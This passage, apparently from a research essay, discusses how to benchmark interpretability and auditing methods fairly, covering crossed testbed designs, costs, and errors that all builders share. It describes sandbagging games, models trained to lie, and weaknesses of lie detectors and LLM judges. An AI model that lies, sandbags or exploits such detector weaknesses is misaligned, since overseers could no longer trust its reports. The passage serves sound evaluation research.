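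In the table, each method leads the runner-up on its own group's testbed, A and B by 0.18 and C by 0.19. Each group could therefore have separately published a clear win using only accurate numbers. Yet the methods' averages over all three testbeds differ by at most 0.013. Each average includes the bonus exactly once, so the comparison is fair.

Three groups are too few to rule out luck, because there are only six ways to pair three methods with three testbeds. If it made no difference who built what, the true pairing would still have the highest average about one time in six. With four groups there are 24 pairings, so the chance falls to about 4%, and with five groups it is below 1%. Building more testbeds per group would make each score more precise, but wouldn't make up for having too few groups.

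As with SFMEB, a large advantage wouldn't show whether A tuned its testbed to its method or just built the kind of network the method is meant for. To find out, the organizers could ask A to describe those networks in advance, then have an outside group build a testbed from the description. If A's method also scores about 0.90 there, it has a real specialty, but if it drops to about 0.70, something about A's own construction helped it.

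### Cost and scarce expertise

Running five programs on five small testbeds would be cheap. Most of the money would go to paying people for their time. *Red Team*, Cadenza Labs' call for dataset builders for Aletheia's Quest, offered each team up to $25,000 plus $2,000 in computing. Nine teams would cost $243,000 at the maximum, and the prizes added $50,000. Games with human solvers are also slow. The solvers in the sandbagging games had 280 person-hours for ten models, or about seven working weeks for one person. AuditBench's design implies more than 11,000 runs (56 models, 13 sets of tools and 16 repetitions), too many to do by hand.

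Testbeds with known circuits can also be expensive because many attempts to train them fail, as Tan and colleagues found. An organizer could save money by reusing published testbeds, but the methods' authors might already have tuned their methods to them.

Suitable people may be harder to find than money. Belinkov co-wrote EAP-IG, helped build MIB, and then organized the shared task and entered it. Mondorf entered that task and a year later was a core organizer of the AIMO challenge. Samuel Marks led the first auditing game and co-wrote the papers on AuditBench and the sandbagging games. This overlap is not improper in a small field, but a rule that excluded everyone with a competing method would exclude many of the people who know how to build a good test.

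The crossed design avoids this problem by letting interested parties build testbeds and measuring how much doing so helps them. It still needs a few neutral people to run the programs and guard the answers, but they don't have to be leading experts on any of the methods. Persuading groups to enter may be harder, because an inventor with a winning paper has little to gain from a table in which the method ranks third. Computing time, prizes and a joint publication would help. It would also help if journals accepted results from such a test in place of a comparison in the author's own paper.

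### Independent people with the same wrong assumption

The calculation can't detect an error that everyone shares. Suppose all three groups believe every concept in a network is a single direction, and they build their methods and testbeds on that assumption. If real networks are messier, all nine scores may be too high, say by 0.10. The diagonal average and the other average are both 0.10 too high, so the difference between them, the own-testbed advantage, is still 0.19. That advantage could even be zero while every method in the table fails on real models.

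The lie-detection contest shows how this can happen among people who have never met. The organizers gave all nine teams of builders the same definition of a lie, which is a statement the model believes to be false. To label a statement as a lie, a builder therefore has to prove what the model believes. As *Did you lie?* (2026) points out, this is already a form of lie detection, so builders tend to include only lies that some existing method can catch.

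This study, from the UK AI Security Institute, also had this problem. Its researchers tested four lie detectors, including a new one of their own, on models they had trained to lie. Three of the detectors, including the new one, used a model's activity or output probabilities, and they did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. The fourth, a judge that read the model's written reasoning, still did well, classifying 82% correctly on average across lies and honest statements. The researchers attribute part of its success to their own checks, which favored beliefs that were visible in the written reasoning.

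EleutherAI found that such a test can also go wrong when it uses trivia questions, because a lie detector can score well by being able to answer them. The group collected 60 questions that a model always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, that the model didn't know the answer. The reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and honest for the rest. Three language models acting as judges told the lies from the honest replies with AUCs between 0.66 and 0.76, even though the replies were identical. They probably used their own ability to answer a question as a guide to whether the model could. Whether a judge could answer the question predicted which replies were lies even better, with an AUC of about 0.82.

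More builders of the same kind wouldn't have exposed either problem. Exposing them takes someone who doubts the shared assumption, or a ground truth from a different source, such as the observed behavior in the AIMO challenge. Even that may not be enough for methods that claim to explain how a network works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey of the field, lists as an open question whether an objectively correct explanation exists. If none exists, a testbed can still show that a method finds what its builder planted, but no contest could show that the method's explanation of a real model is the true one.
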